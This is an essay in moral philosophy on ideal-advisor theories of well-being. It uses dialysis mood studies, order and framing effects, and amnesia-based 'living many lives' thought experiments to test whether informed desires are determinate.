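Tupa's objection doesn't challenge the first claim, and psychologists have tested something close to it. People with serious illnesses tend to rate their lives higher than healthy people expect. In a 1978 study, dialysis patients put their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed 0.39. The healthy people may have imagined the illness inaccurately. But the patients may also have rated their lives too highly, perhaps to avoid seeming to complain to their carers, or because they remembered their best moments more easily than long stretches of mild misery.

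To find out which, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, compared the everyday moods of 49 patients whose kidneys had failed with those of healthy people. The patients spent about three hours, three times a week, attached to a machine that filtered their blood. The researchers matched each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race and of similar age and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random times through the day, and rated their mood just before each beep from 2 (very pleasant) to −2 (very unpleasant). People in each group answered about 40 times on average.

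The participants also estimated how they would divide their time among the same five moods in a typical week, and in the week just past. Then they read a description of a dialysis patient's life and imagined that it was their own. Nearly all the healthy participants imagined having lived that way for at least a year. The patients also imagined never having had kidney disease. The averages were as follows:

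| Mood, from −2 to 2 | Patients | Healthy people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Recalled for that week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Estimated for a typical week, at the end | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Imagined on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined without kidney disease | 1.16 | – |

The two groups' recorded moods differed by only 0.13 points, which could easily be chance. The study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.23 points, so dialysis may lower mood a little, but probably not by much. The healthy participants expected dialysis to lower their mood by about one point, roughly eight times the recorded difference, and to make their average mood unpleasant. The patients did not seem to be exaggerating, since their memories of the week matched what they had recorded.

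But the patients were much less accurate about life without illness. They thought their mood would have averaged 1.16 if they had never been ill, well above what healthy people recorded. On average they were 49 years old and had been on dialysis for just over three years, so most had presumably spent decades in reasonable health. If Riis and colleagues are right about the error, people can live both kinds of life and still misjudge the difference between them. The evidence is indirect, because nobody recorded these patients' moods before they fell ill, and the comparison relies on matched healthy people instead.

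The sample may also be biased, since only 35 percent of the eligible patients agreed to take part and the cheerful ones might have been more willing. Riis and colleagues gave a short questionnaire to most of the patients who refused, and those who answered rated their average mood at 0.74. This is reassuring, though the handheld computers were meant to improve on summary ratings like this one. The patients who took part also reported being no more tired than the healthy people, which is surprising because Abdel-Kader, Jhamb and colleagues (2014), in *Ecological momentary assessment of fatigue, sleepiness, and exhaustion in ESKD*, note that many people on dialysis experience significant fatigue.

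Henry et al. knew of only these two published studies that had tracked dialysis patients from moment to moment. Abdel-Kader and colleagues were studying how tiredness varies by day and hour, so they did not repeat the comparison of moods. The direct evidence that healthy people are so wrong about dialysis therefore comes mainly from 49 pairs of people in and around one city in Michigan.

### Asking a stranger

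Someone else's experience can also improve a forecast. In *Why the brain talks to itself*, Gilbert and Wilson (2009) describe how people ordinarily predict their feelings by simulating an event and using their emotional reaction to the simulation as a guide to how the real event will feel. If the simulation leaves something out, the forecast will be wrong. One way to avoid this is to ask someone who has been through the event instead of simulating it.

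*The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert et al., 2009) reports two experiments that tested this. In the first, according to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, 33 female undergraduates each went on a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. Beforehand, some saw the man's photograph and a profile he had written, while others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. Each woman predicted how much she would enjoy the date, then received whichever information she had not yet seen before meeting him. Predictions based on another woman's report were about half as far off as those based on the profile. The researchers analysed 25 predictions, presumably because the first woman to meet each of the eight men had no earlier report to use.

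In the second experiment, 88 students each wrote a story that would supposedly reveal whether they were personality type A, B or C. Half the students read full descriptions of the types and predicted how they would feel about each result. The other half made their predictions knowing only how one other student had felt on being classed as a C. The researchers then told everyone that they were a C, the type whose relationships end because the partner finds someone better. Students who had relied on the other student's reaction made prediction errors that were 63 percent smaller than those of students who had read the descriptions.

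Most participants in the first experiment didn't believe that this method worked. Three-quarters of the women thought the profile would have helped them more than the other woman's report.

These results fit the report model at least as well as they fit the model of an advisor who lives every life. Like Mary outside the Mystery Closet, the women who predicted best knew how much someone else had enjoyed the experience but almost nothing about what it would be like.

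The method also depends on people being alike. In Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010), Gilbert predicts that two randomly chosen people who ranked all human experiences from best to worst would agree almost completely. He accepts that other people's reactions are a poor guide where responses vary widely, such as in choosing a favourite number. Being warm and well fed is good for nearly everyone, but responses to ten years in a convent may vary widely.

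In *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings*, Walsh and Ayton (2009) asked how people predict their happiness when they have both a description of a condition and reports from people living with it, as they usually do outside a laboratory. In the first of five studies, 591 people, nearly all of them students, imagined being diagnosed with a chronic illness and predicted their happiness a year later on a scale from 1 to 9. Some read about kidney disease and dialysis. Others learned only that ten people with the illness, which was not named, reported an average happiness of 6.5. A third group got both. Those who read only about the disease made the lowest predictions. Those who saw only the number made the highest, but even they expected to be less happy than 6.5.

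Walsh and Ayton then tried to find out why people discounted the patients' average happiness. They invented a disease called piciloma so that nobody would have prior ideas about it. They raised the number of patients behind the average from ten to a thousand, and in the last study they lengthened the scale. People still predicted they would be less happy than the patients when the patients' average was high, and happier when it was low. Walsh and Ayton treat this as a mistake, but they couldn't test the predictions because the disease wasn't real. They used the patients' average as their best estimate of how happy each respondent would be. This assumes that the respondents resemble the patients, and a respondent who thought she was different may have been right.

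Psychologists also disagree about how bad people's unaided forecasts are. The usual view is that people overestimate how strongly and for how long events will affect them, an error called the impact bias. Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that some of the apparent error arises because people predict how they will feel about an event, while researchers later measure how they feel in general. Wilson and Gilbert objected, and Levine and colleagues replied in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013) that the pattern in their data held after the changes their critics had recommended. The dialysis study is less vulnerable to this mismatch because it used the same five moods for the predictions and the recordings. Even so, a healthy person who imagines a week on dialysis may think mostly about the machine and little about the rest of the week.

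### When the feeling is no longer in dispute

Suppose a keen mountaineer reads the dialysis study and fully accepts that she would be about as cheerful on dialysis as she is now. She may still want very much to avoid it, because she wants to climb in the Himalayas, not just to be in a good mood. Riis and colleagues allow for this, pointing out that people also value meaning, achievement and identity, which may have little to do with mood.

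Suppose a patient who used to climb has taken up breeding orchids and no longer misses the mountains. She and the mountaineer could agree on every mood rating and still disagree about which life is better, and a more accurate forecast would not settle their disagreement. These studies test whether people can predict how a life will feel, so they can't establish whose valuation should count once everyone knows how it feels.

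The question is hardest when someone has adapted to her life, as the orchid breeder has. She may have discovered pleasures in a quiet life that she had never stopped to notice, and that the mountaineer can't yet appreciate. In that case, an advisor who had lived her life would know something important about its value. But perhaps she has only stopped wanting what she can't have. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster compared this kind of change to that of the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. An advisor who had adapted in this way would rate the life too highly.

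Another possibility is that the patients feel worse than healthy people but use the words differently. Someone who has been very ill might call a mood "very pleasant" that she would once have called "slightly pleasant". Riis and colleagues can't rule this out, but they doubt it, because the gap between patients' and outsiders' ratings persists on scales designed to prevent this shift in meaning. Even if they are right, they have shown only that the patients really feel well. A person can feel well because she has found new things to enjoy or because she expects less, and her mood may be the same in both cases.

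One result counts against the simplest version of the sour grapes explanation. The patients thought that without kidney disease they would have been happier than healthy people actually are, so they hadn't talked themselves out of wanting to be well. They may still have lowered their expectations of work or travel, which the study didn't examine.

Adaptation also causes trouble for an advisor who judges lives by how they feel. If people adapt to most circumstances as well as these patients seem to have done, an advisor who lived each life for long enough would find many of them about equally pleasant. He would then have to choose between them on some other basis, such as how much he cared about climbing mountains, and how much he cared might depend on which life he was living at the time.

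## Does the way facts are presented change what an informed person wants?

An advisor who learns about lives only from descriptions may read the facts or watch them on film, and he has to take in some before others. If the form or order affects what he wants, two advisors could know the same facts about a woman's possible lives and want different lives for her. A theory that defines her good as what she would want if informed would then give two answers, or none.

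### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Most idealisers say little about how the information should reach the person, but Richard Brandt says a great deal. He wanted to replace talk of what is good with talk of what people would rationally desire, so that psychological evidence could settle the question. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt took his method from real psychotherapy, keeping only the parts in which a therapist confronts a patient with facts and logic.

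Suppose a woman has disliked dogs since one bit her when she was five. Brandt's treatment would go roughly like this:

1. She isolates the dislike itself. Brandt is interested in intrinsic desires and aversions, which would persist even if she put the probable consequences out of her mind. If she avoids dogs only because she expects them to bite, correcting that belief is enough.
2. She gathers the relevant facts. According to Velleman, she may draw on the science of her day, on other claims that publicly accessible evidence justifies, and on the principles of logic. A fact is relevant if its content would affect this particular desire.
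3. She represents each fact to herself in an "ideally vivid" way. Reciting that most dogs are friendly won't do. She should picture the friendly dogs on her street in as much detail as she can.
4. She does this repeatedly and "at an appropriate time". The thought of a friendly dog will presumably do more for her while she is backing away from one than while she is filling in a tax return.
5. If the dislike would fade under this treatment, it is irrational. If it would survive, it is rational, and so is any new desire that the treatment would produce.

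She doesn't have to go through with any of this, because the definition concerns what would happen if she did. Because of the limit in the second step, a smoker in 1930 could have completed the whole treatment without learning that smoking causes lung cancer. The second step also excludes facts that affect all of a person's desires at once. If dwelling on the size of the universe made the woman lose interest in everything, Brandt would not count that against her wish to see her grandchildren.

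Brandt also excludes a therapist's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced moods such as relaxation. Any of these might change a person's desires by passing on somebody else's values, and Brandt wants only facts and logic to change them.

Brandt's definition has the odd result that a desire counts as rational if no amount of vividly repeating the facts would weaken it. Sennett gives the example of an alcoholic with such a craving, who keeps drinking after losing his family, job and friends. Brandt accepted this result, remarking that people learn some desires so firmly in childhood that nothing will extinguish them. Sennett regards such cravings as clear examples of irrationality, and suggests that desires that facts can't change might be neither rational nor irrational. He traces the result to Brandt's decision to consider only how a person's desires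 do respond to the facts, and not how they should.

### The same fact in words and pictures

Velleman objects that a person can represent the same fact in different words, in images, or in some other medium, and that these representations can affect her desires differently. If so, what she would want after representing the facts vividly depends on which vivid representation she uses.

Brandt's Harvard professor is wondering whether to move to Los Angeles. Suppose one relevant fact is that it hardly ever rains there. He could read the annual rainfall in inches, watch a film of people eating lunch outdoors in January, or look at photographs of brown hillsides in September. The film might make him want to go, and the photographs might make him want to stay. Telling him to represent the fact in an ideally vivid way doesn't help, because the film and the photographs can both be as vivid as he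 likes.

A defender of Brandt could reply that the film and the photographs show different facts, one about lunch and one about hillsides, and that the professor should have both. This is a good reply and probably deals with many cases. But the professor still has to represent each fact in some form, and the form can affect what he wants even when the content is nearly the same.

Trendel, Mazodier and Vohs (2018) tested something close to this with product recalls and warnings about misleading advertisements. They compared plain descriptive text with pictures, text that evoked images, and instructions to imagine the scene. They measured explicit attitudes, which people report when asked, and implicit attitudes, which are automatic and may go unreported. The image-based versions did more than plain text to turn implicit attitudes from positive to negative, even where both changed explicit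 attitudes by similar amounts. So two people could receive the same warning in different forms, say the same thing about the product, and still have different automatic reactions to it. A theorist who asks what an informed person would want has to decide which of these responses counts as wanting.

The philosopher Neil Sinhababu's work suggests another way to defend a single answer. He proposes, in a principle that Miyazono discusses, that a vivid representation increases the *effects* of a desire. On this view, a photograph of a cake makes someone's existing desire for cake move her more, but it needn't make the desire stronger. Different media could then push the professor in different directions while his underlying desires stayed the same, and an advisor theory could appeal to those desires. But someone would have to work out how strong they are, and Brandt's ideal vividness would no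 longer be a neutral way to measure them, because vividness affects the choices and feelings that ordinarily reveal their strength.

### Being informed and being swayed

Loeb thinks the trouble comes from defining a person's good by what information *causes* her to want. Information can change what she wants because she understands it or because of how it was presented. A theory that counts every desire the information causes can't distinguish between these two effects.

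In an experiment that Neuroscience News describes in *Emotional Images Sway People More than Emotional Words*, participants drank more after seeing pictures of pleasant things, such as a cute dog, and less after seeing pictures of unpleasant things, such as a gun. Words that people had rated as equally emotive had no such effect. The participants told the UC San Diego researchers that they felt no different. The pictures changed how much they drank without giving them any information about the drink.

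Brandt can exclude this case, since he counts only effects that are due to the content of relevant information. The film of Los Angeles is harder for him to exclude, because it informs the professor about the weather and may also charm him. To find out how much of his new enthusiasm comes from the content alone, we would have to know how the content would have affected him if it had been presented in no form, and nobody can take in a fact that way. Nor can Brandt define the right form as the one that gives each fact as much influence as it deserves, because how much influence a fact deserves is a question about value, and he wanted a definition of "good" that contained no value words.

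Sobel has more room to reply than Brandt does. If idealising is meant to produce an accurate forecast, we can criticise a presentation for giving a false impression of what an option would be like without first deciding how good the option is. For example, Sobel can reject a genuine photograph of the only green hill in a county because it would mislead someone about the county's landscape. Loeb's objection still applies when two presentations give equally accurate impressions but produce different desires.

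### Why order is worse for desires than for beliefs

Order can affect a judgment even when every item arrives in the same medium. Suppose the professor rates how much he wants to move on a scale from 0 to 100. He starts at 50, and each time he learns something he moves halfway towards the score that fits the new item. One fact deserves 80 and the other deserves 20. The two orders give:

> 80 first: 50 → 65 → 42.5
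>
> 20 first: 50 → 35 → 57.5

If he moves only when his rating is above 50, he stays at Harvard in the first case and leaves in the second. He learns the same two facts in both cases. His decisions differ because the last fact he learns accounts for half of his final rating, while the first fact and his starting point account for a quarter each.

Beliefs needn't depend on order in this way. Suppose he thinks a neighbourhood is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, which gives odds of 1 to 1. He then gets two independent pieces of evidence. One is four times as likely if the neighbourhood is safe as if it is unsafe, and the other is half as likely. Under Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising degrees of belief in light of evidence, he multiplies the odds by 4 and by ½, and ends at 2 to 1 in favour of safety whichever he does first. The order can matter if it is itself evidence, for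 instance because an estate agent chose it to impress him, but then he has different evidence with each order.

Brandt tells people to represent the same fact repeatedly because the repetition changes what they want, whereas a Bayesian who hears the same fact a second time learns nothing new and doesn't change his mind.

This suggests a difference between order effects on belief and order effects on desire. If the professor's belief about the neighbourhood depends on which report he read first, he has made a mistake, and an ideal advisor by definition doesn't make such mistakes. It is much less clear that either 42.5 or 57.5 is a mistaken level of desire for Los Angeles. A theorist who calls one of them distorted seems to need a correct level to compare it with. On a full information account, the correct level is whatever an informed person would have, and here an informed person could have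 either.

The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. Some effects of order on desire come from a false impression, like the one toothpaste gives in Sobel's ice-cream test. Sobel can correct for it without knowing how much anyone ought to like the ice cream. We can also know that something has gone wrong without knowing the right answer, because if the same facts lead to two different ratings, the facts alone didn't determine the rating.

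So a theorist could reasonably require that the advisor's desires not depend on order. But this requirement is too weak to select a desire. A man who always ended at 42.5 would satisfy it, as would one who always ended at 57.5. He could also move halfway towards the first item and then a third of the way towards the second, which gives 50 in either order because it averages his starting point and the two facts equally. But the facts about Los Angeles don't show that he should give all three equal weight.

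### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether careful, well-trained people avoid order effects in their moral judgments. They compared professional philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities.

In one pair of cases, a runaway boxcar is heading towards five people. In Switch, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, you can stop it only by pushing a man in front of it. People rated each action on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. Those who saw Push first tended to condemn it and then rate Switch just as harshly, while those who saw Switch first were more likely to accept it and still condemn Push. Schwitzgebel (2011) reported that 73 percent of philosophers rated the two cases alike when Push came first, compared with 54 percent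 when Switch did. The order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else.

The researchers then asked about the doctrine of the double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good result is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect. The doctrine would justify treating Push as worse than Switch. Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) reports that 62 percent of philosophers endorsed it if they had seen Switch first, and 46 percent if they had seen Push first. When the researchers also arranged a second pair of cases to influence people in the same direction, the figures were 70 and 28 percent. People with a doctorate in philosophy and a specialism or competence in ethics showed a similar split, at 62 and 29 percent.

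Three years later, Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tried to eliminate the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In place of Push, some respondents saw Drop, in which a lever drops the victim in front of the boxcar without anyone touching him. Half of all respondents were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and had to wait at least fifteen seconds before answering. They took about twice as long to respond, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. The researchers also did not find smaller effects among philosophers who said they were experts on these cases or already had stable opinions about them.

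| Respondents and cases | Rated alike, Switch first | Rated alike, Switch second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Philosophers, 2012, Push | 54% | 73% |
| All respondents, 2015, Push | 24% | 45% |
| All respondents, 2015, Drop | 46% | 70% |
| Ethics professors, 2015, Push or Drop | 26% | 56% |

The ethics professors' shift looks especially large, but the comparison included only 99 of them, and the difference between them and other philosophers could be due to chance.

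The 2015 study also tested wording, which brings it closer to Velleman's objection. In one story, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone intervenes. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one in four chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody. Some people read a version that described the same outcomes in terms of deaths. On the first such story they saw, 79 percent of philosophers chose the gamble when the wording was about deaths, and 32 percent when it was about people saved. Schwitzgebel and Cushman consider whether readers took "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200, in which case the two versions would have conveyed different facts. They doubt it, partly because experts on such puzzles presumably knew that the numbers were exact.

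These results count against the hope that ordinary reflection will make desires independent of presentation. It is unclear how much they tell us about judging lives, because the participants were judging whether strangers' deaths were acceptable, not which life they wanted for themselves. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, argue that order changes judgments only of actions people normally find acceptable, and only when people judge them straight after an action they find unacceptable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's later data fit this only roughly, since ratings of Push also shifted a little, though ratings of Switch moved by far the most. If the effect does work this way, it may come from a wish to be consistent after condemning something. It may then not arise when somebody compares life as a teacher with life as a nurse, since they may condemn neither.

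An ideal advisor would also give his verdict after learning everything, whereas most of the order effects appeared in ratings people gave as they went along, before they knew what the next case would be. The closest thing to such a verdict in these studies is the answer to the question about double effect, which came after everyone had read all the cases. Order had a striking effect on those answers in 2012, but the effect did not reappear in 2015, when 59 percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62 percent after seeing it second. Only 66 philosophers in the later study had taken part under conditions close to the original, too few to show that the earlier result was a fluke. Still, the evidence for order effects is weakest for judgments made after seeing all the cases, which are the ones that matter most for ideal advisors.

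### What a theorist could do about it

The most natural remedy is to give the advisor all the facts at once. Rosati describes the appeal of a "birds-eye point of view" from which a person could take in all her possible lives together. If a mind could hold that much, this would remove the effect of order, since no fact would come first. But the medium could still matter. A newspaper's front page presents all its stories at once, and its editor still has to choose the headline. Presenting everything at once also wouldn't suit Brandt, whose treatment depends on repetition and timing.

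A theorist could instead have the advisor use every medium, so that the professor reads the rainfall figures, watches the film and studies the photographs. This should help when each leaves something out. But someone has to choose the proportions, since he could watch the film ten times and glance at the figures once, or do the reverse. The disease story also gives some reason for caution. When people went on to a similar story with the opposite wording, their choices were closer to an even split. The two wordings could have corrected each other, but it could equally be that some people repeated their first answer to be consistent.

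Averaging over all the possible orders at least gives a definite result. The average of 42.5 and 57.5 is 50. The number of orders grows very quickly, and ten facts already have more than three million, but this is only a practical problem and a standard of well-being doesn't have to be practical. It is more serious that the average depends on how we count facts. Suppose we split the fact that deserves 20 into two smaller facts that each deserve 20. There are now three places where the favourable fact can come:

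| Order of the facts | Final rating |
| --- | --- |
| 80, 20, 20 | 31.25 |
| 20, 80, 20 | 38.75 |
| 20, 20, 80 | 53.75 |

The average falls from 50 to 41.25, although the professor has learned nothing new. To prevent this, a theorist would have to say how much each part of a fact should count. An average may also be a rating that no informed version of the professor would have, but these theories were supposed to base his good on something he would want.

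The last remedy is to count only desires that would survive every accurate presentation. This is the most promising of the four, because many desires would pass this test. Railton's Lonnie-Plus will want Lonnie to drink clear fluids and not milk, however anyone presents the facts about dehydration to him. Where different presentations lead to different desires, the theorist can say that neither option is better for the person. That may be true of some choices between good jobs in pleasant cities.

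But "every accurate presentation" includes some very strange ones. Ten thousand accurate photographs of traffic jams might put the professor off a city he would otherwise have loved. If such presentations count, few of his desires will survive. A theorist who excludes them needs a reason, and "they would sway him too much" assumes that we already know how much traffic should matter to him. Survival also can't be enough on its own, since the alcoholic's craving would survive every photograph.

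## Can one person live many lives and judge them fairly?

An advisor who lives the lives she compares doesn't need films or rainfall tables, because she experiences each life as the person living it would. But she can't live two lives at once, so she still has to live them in some order, and a life can change her much more than a photograph of brown hillsides can.

In his 1994 paper, Sobel considered two ways one advisor could live many lives. In the serial version, she lives them one after another and remembers the earlier ones. In the amnesia version, she forgets each life before the next begins and recovers all the memories at the end. According to the post that crazy88 co-wrote, Sobel thought the amnesia version was the most plausible way for an advisor to get the experience she needs, but he still didn't think it would work.

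### The first kiss

Sobel uses a first kiss to show what goes wrong on the serial version. Suppose the advisor has already lived several lives with plenty of kissing in them, and is now living one in which a shy nineteen-year-old kisses someone for the first time. After so many kisses, the advisor can't experience this one as someone who has never kissed anyone. She can't wonder whether she is doing it right, for example, because she already knows. She can therefore go through every event in this life and still miss what one of its most important evenings was like.

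*Phenomenal Well-Being* (Campbell 2006) gives the example of a public event, President Kennedy's assassination in 1963, that occurs in several of a person's possible lives. The advisor hears of it in each life, but it is news only the first time. In the second life she would know the date in advance, and might spend that November dreading it or trying to warn Dallas by telephone. If she did call, she would no longer be living the life she was supposed to test.

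The same difficulty arises for any life whose character depends on what the person hasn't done or doesn't know. A mathematician may spend ten years on a problem without knowing whether it has a solution. An advisor who solved it two lives ago can repeat the calculations but can't feel the same doubt. Someone who grows up in a closed religious community may be content partly because she doesn't know how other people live, whereas the advisor has lived as those people do.

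Commitment raises a similar problem. A woman who has loved the same man since school may value her marriage partly because she has never pictured herself with anyone else. The advisor remembers four other husbands from the other lives she has lived, two of whom she liked better. She can make the same vows and mean them, but she knows how well she would have managed without him.

Living the most innocent life first would let the advisor avoid all this for only one life. If two of the lives open to the nineteen-year-old include a first kiss, each with a different person, the advisor can live only one of them before having kissed anyone, so no order is right for both.

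The advisor should still begin with the person's own history, not a blank mind. To know what remarrying would be like for a sixty-year-old widow, the advisor needs the widow's forty years of marriage behind her too. A life is fresh, in the sense that matters here, when the advisor brings only the person's history to it. Anything extra produces carry-over, the effect of one experience on how a later one feels or how the advisor judges it. Carry-over can spoil the forecast even when it makes the advisor wiser. For example, an advisor who starved in an earlier life may enjoy bread more than the actual person ever will.

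### Averaging over the orders

The testers in Sobel's ice-cream example varied the order of the flavours, so that toothpaste wouldn't always spoil the same one. An advisor could also vary the order of the lives, but whether this would help depends on how the lives affect each other.

Suppose the advisor rates each life from 0 to 100 as she lives it. She would give a teacher's life 60 and a nurse's life 64 if she had not already lived the other. Whichever she lives second gets 10 points less, because much of it is already familiar to her.

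| Order | Teacher (A) | Nurse (B) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A first | 60 | 54 |
| B first | 50 | 64 |
| Average | 55 | 59 |

Teaching scores 6 points higher if she teaches first, and nursing scores 14 points higher if she nurses first. Averaged over both orders, nursing leads by 4, the same lead it has when she comes to both lives fresh. Each life's average score is too low, but by the same amount, so the comparison is still correct.

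Now suppose A is a life on a remote island and B is a life in a large city. Someone with no memory of the other life would give the island 64 points and the city 60. Someone who remembers the city finds the island dull and misses the cinemas, so the island loses 20 points if it comes second. Someone who remembers the island finds the city a little noisy, so the city loses only 2.

| Order | Island (A) | City (B) |
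| --- | --- | --- |
| A first | 64 | 58 |
| B first | 44 | 60 |
| Average | 54 | 59 |

The average puts the city ahead by 5 points, although the island is better when both are fresh. In general, for two lives:

> A's average lead = A's fresh lead − ½ × (points B takes from A − points A takes from B)

The last term disappears only if the two lives spoil each other equally, so averaging works only when carry-over is even. When it is uneven, the better life may still have the higher average if its fresh lead is large enough, but the averages don't show whether the life with the higher average is the better one. Here the island's fresh lead was 4 and the correction was 9.

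Medical researchers have the same problem in crossover trials, in which each patient takes two drugs in turn. Having half the patients start with each drug doesn't remove the bias if one drug stays in the body much longer than the other. Researchers usually leave a gap between treatments so the first drug can wear off.

Carry-over between lives is probably often uneven. A life that depends on innocence or ignorance suffers badly when it comes after a worldly one, while the worldly life may hardly suffer when the order is reversed. If so, averaging systematically favours some ways of living, as well as adding random errors, and life in the closed religious community will tend to be rated lower than it should be.

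Adding more lives makes this worse. Ten lives, like ten facts, can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and each life would come first in only a tenth of them, so nine-tenths of the ratings in any life's average would come from someone who had already lived at least one of the others.

The advisor could make better use of the two island and city trials by comparing only the score each life gets when it comes first, 64 for the island and 60 for the city. But an advisor who remembers everything can live only one life first. For every life to come first, she would have to forget the others, or separate copies of her would each have to live one.

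She could also try to correct her ratings, as a taster who has just brushed her teeth might allow for the toothpaste. She might reason that an evening seems dull to her only because she has had so many like it, and that it would thrill someone who hadn't. She may well be right, and her memories of a first life would help her. But she would be working out how the evening would feel to someone else, as the advisor on the report model does.

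### Forgetting each life before the next

The amnesia version gives the advisor the fresh starts she needs. In full, it would go something like this:

1. The advisor begins as the person is now, with the person's memories, tastes and habits.
2. She lives one possible life to its end, without knowing that she is an advisor.
3. She forgets that life and returns to the state she began in.
4. She does the same for each of the other lives.
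5. She recovers her memories of all of them.
6. She considers which life she would want the actual person to want.

The third step has to remove habits, skills and fears as well as memories. A pianist with severe amnesia may still be able to play, and a woman may stay afraid of dogs after forgetting the bite that caused her fear. If the advisor forgot the city but kept her city habits, she would be restless on the island without knowing why. That would also be carry-over, and she would be less able to allow for it than an advisor who remembered its source.

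Campbell compares the process to waking from a dream that seemed real and recalling it vividly. He calls it "perspective-hopping" and lets his advisor return to any life as often as she likes. Loeb had objected that repetition can make people bored, bitter or indifferent. Campbell replies that an advisor who forgets goes through each repetition as if for the first time.

If the third step works, every first kiss feels like the first. The island gets its 64 and the city its 60, with no averaging. The deceived husband can also live his whole life believing that his wife is faithful. Campbell points out that the advisor might even discover such deceptions by comparing lives. Suppose a woman dies happy in one life, and a second life is identical until its last year, when she learns that her husband has been having an affair. An advisor who remembers both lives knows that the husband was unfaithful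 in the first one too.

The remaining difficulties are in the last two steps, where the advisor has to remember all the lives and judge them.

### What a recovered memory might leave out

As crazy88 explains it, Sobel objects that suddenly remembering a life from one evaluative viewpoint may be very unlike living it from another. The advisor spent forty years on the island, and at the fifth step she remembers them all at once, along with the city, the convent and everything else.

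Remembering an experience can be very different from living through it, but the difference might not matter when judging the experience. A woman who has been married for thirty years may remember that her first kiss terrified her, and now find this funny. Her amusement is plainly different from the terror, yet it would be odd to say that she doesn't know what the kiss was like, or that she can't tell whether she is glad to have had it. Sobel therefore needs to show that the memory leaves out something that ought to affect her verdict.

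Campbell notes that people may remember the most intense moments and the end of a long experience better than the rest. A woman who spent thirty contented years as a librarian and then had a miserable final illness might remember mainly the illness. Campbell therefore requires that his advisor be able to recall how each moment felt at the time, whatever she came to think of it later. This seems fair to ask of an ideal advisor, since Railton has already given her unlimited powers of thought.

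Beaulieu (1997) goes further in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*. He was replying to Rosati, but one of his arguments also applies to Sobel. He holds that someone with a good enough memory could appreciate differing viewpoints. On this view, the advisor would remember the island as the islander saw it, not only as a place where she once lived.

This is convincing for sensations and moods, but less so for beliefs and commitments. Suppose that in one life the advisor was a nun who was certain that God had called her, and in another she was a doctor who thought religion was a waste of time. With a perfect memory, she knows exactly how certain she felt in each life. If remembering the convent makes her certain again, then while she remembers it she sees the doctor's life as a nun would. If it doesn't, she remembers having been certain without being certain now, and she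 sees the convent as an outsider would. More detailed memories of both lives can't make her believe and disbelieve at the same time.

Campbell imagines an advisor comparing a life as a sadist with a life as a philanthropist. He concedes that nobody could fully appreciate the delight of causing suffering and the delight of relieving it at the same time, but he denies that the comparison requires this. People easily compare chocolate and strawberry ice cream, even though nobody can fully appreciate both at once.

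The reply works for ice cream because the taster's preferences stay the same while she moves from one bowl to the other. In his review of Rosati's paper, Norlin notes that eating liquorice ice cream doesn't leave you with different tastes than eating peach would, but a lifetime as a sadist presumably does change what you like. The advisor can alternate between her two memories as often as she wants, but she must eventually say which life is better, and she will have some set of preferences when she does.

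### The viewpoint at the end

Sobel argues that this final set of preferences colours every memory. When the amnesia ends, the advisor's memories of all the lives have helped to form her viewpoint. It may differ so much from the viewpoint she had inside any one of them that she can't judge that life adequately. The carry-over that the amnesia was meant to prevent would then return when she judges the lives.

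Suppose that the nun and the doctor would each rate both lives as follows:

| Life | Rated by the nun | Rated by the doctor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convent | 80 | 40 |
| Medicine | 30 | 70 |

The advisor remembers both viewpoints perfectly, so she knows all four numbers. Let *w* be the weight that her final viewpoint gives to the nun's way of seeing things, from 0 to 1, and let the doctor's have the rest. Then she rates the two lives like this:

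> convent = 80*w* + 40(1 − *w*) = 40 + 40*w*
>
> medicine = 30*w* + 70(1 − *w*) = 70 − 40*w*

The two are equal when *w* is 0.375. If *w* is higher, she leans further towards the nun and prefers the convent, and if it is lower, she prefers medicine. At 0.5 the convent wins by 60 to 50, and at 0.3 medicine wins by 58 to 52. She has made no mistake about what either life was like. Her preference depends on how much each life has shaped her, and nothing in the description of the amnesia version determines how much that should be.

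Comparing each woman's rating of her own life, 80 for the nun and 70 for the doctor, would avoid having to choose *w*. But this works only if the two women use the scale in the same way. It would also rank highest whichever life made the person living it most enthusiastic, which could be the heroin addict's.

If the memories came back straight after the last life, she would judge all the lives as the person who had just lived that one, and the order would matter again. This bias is easy to remove if she returns to her starting state before the memories come back. In Campbell's picture she does roughly this, because she wakes from each dream as herself. She then judges the lives as the person she actually is today, with an enormous number of new memories.

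Having her judge from her present outlook would at least give a definite starting point. But a person can't recover the memory of forty years in a convent and still see things exactly as she did before. If the memories barely affect her values, her judgment depends entirely on her present outlook, and she can't learn from experience that it was too narrow. If they change her values a great deal, she is no longer judging as the person she is today. How much they change her may depend on details that nobody has specified, such as the order in which she recovers the memories of different lives.

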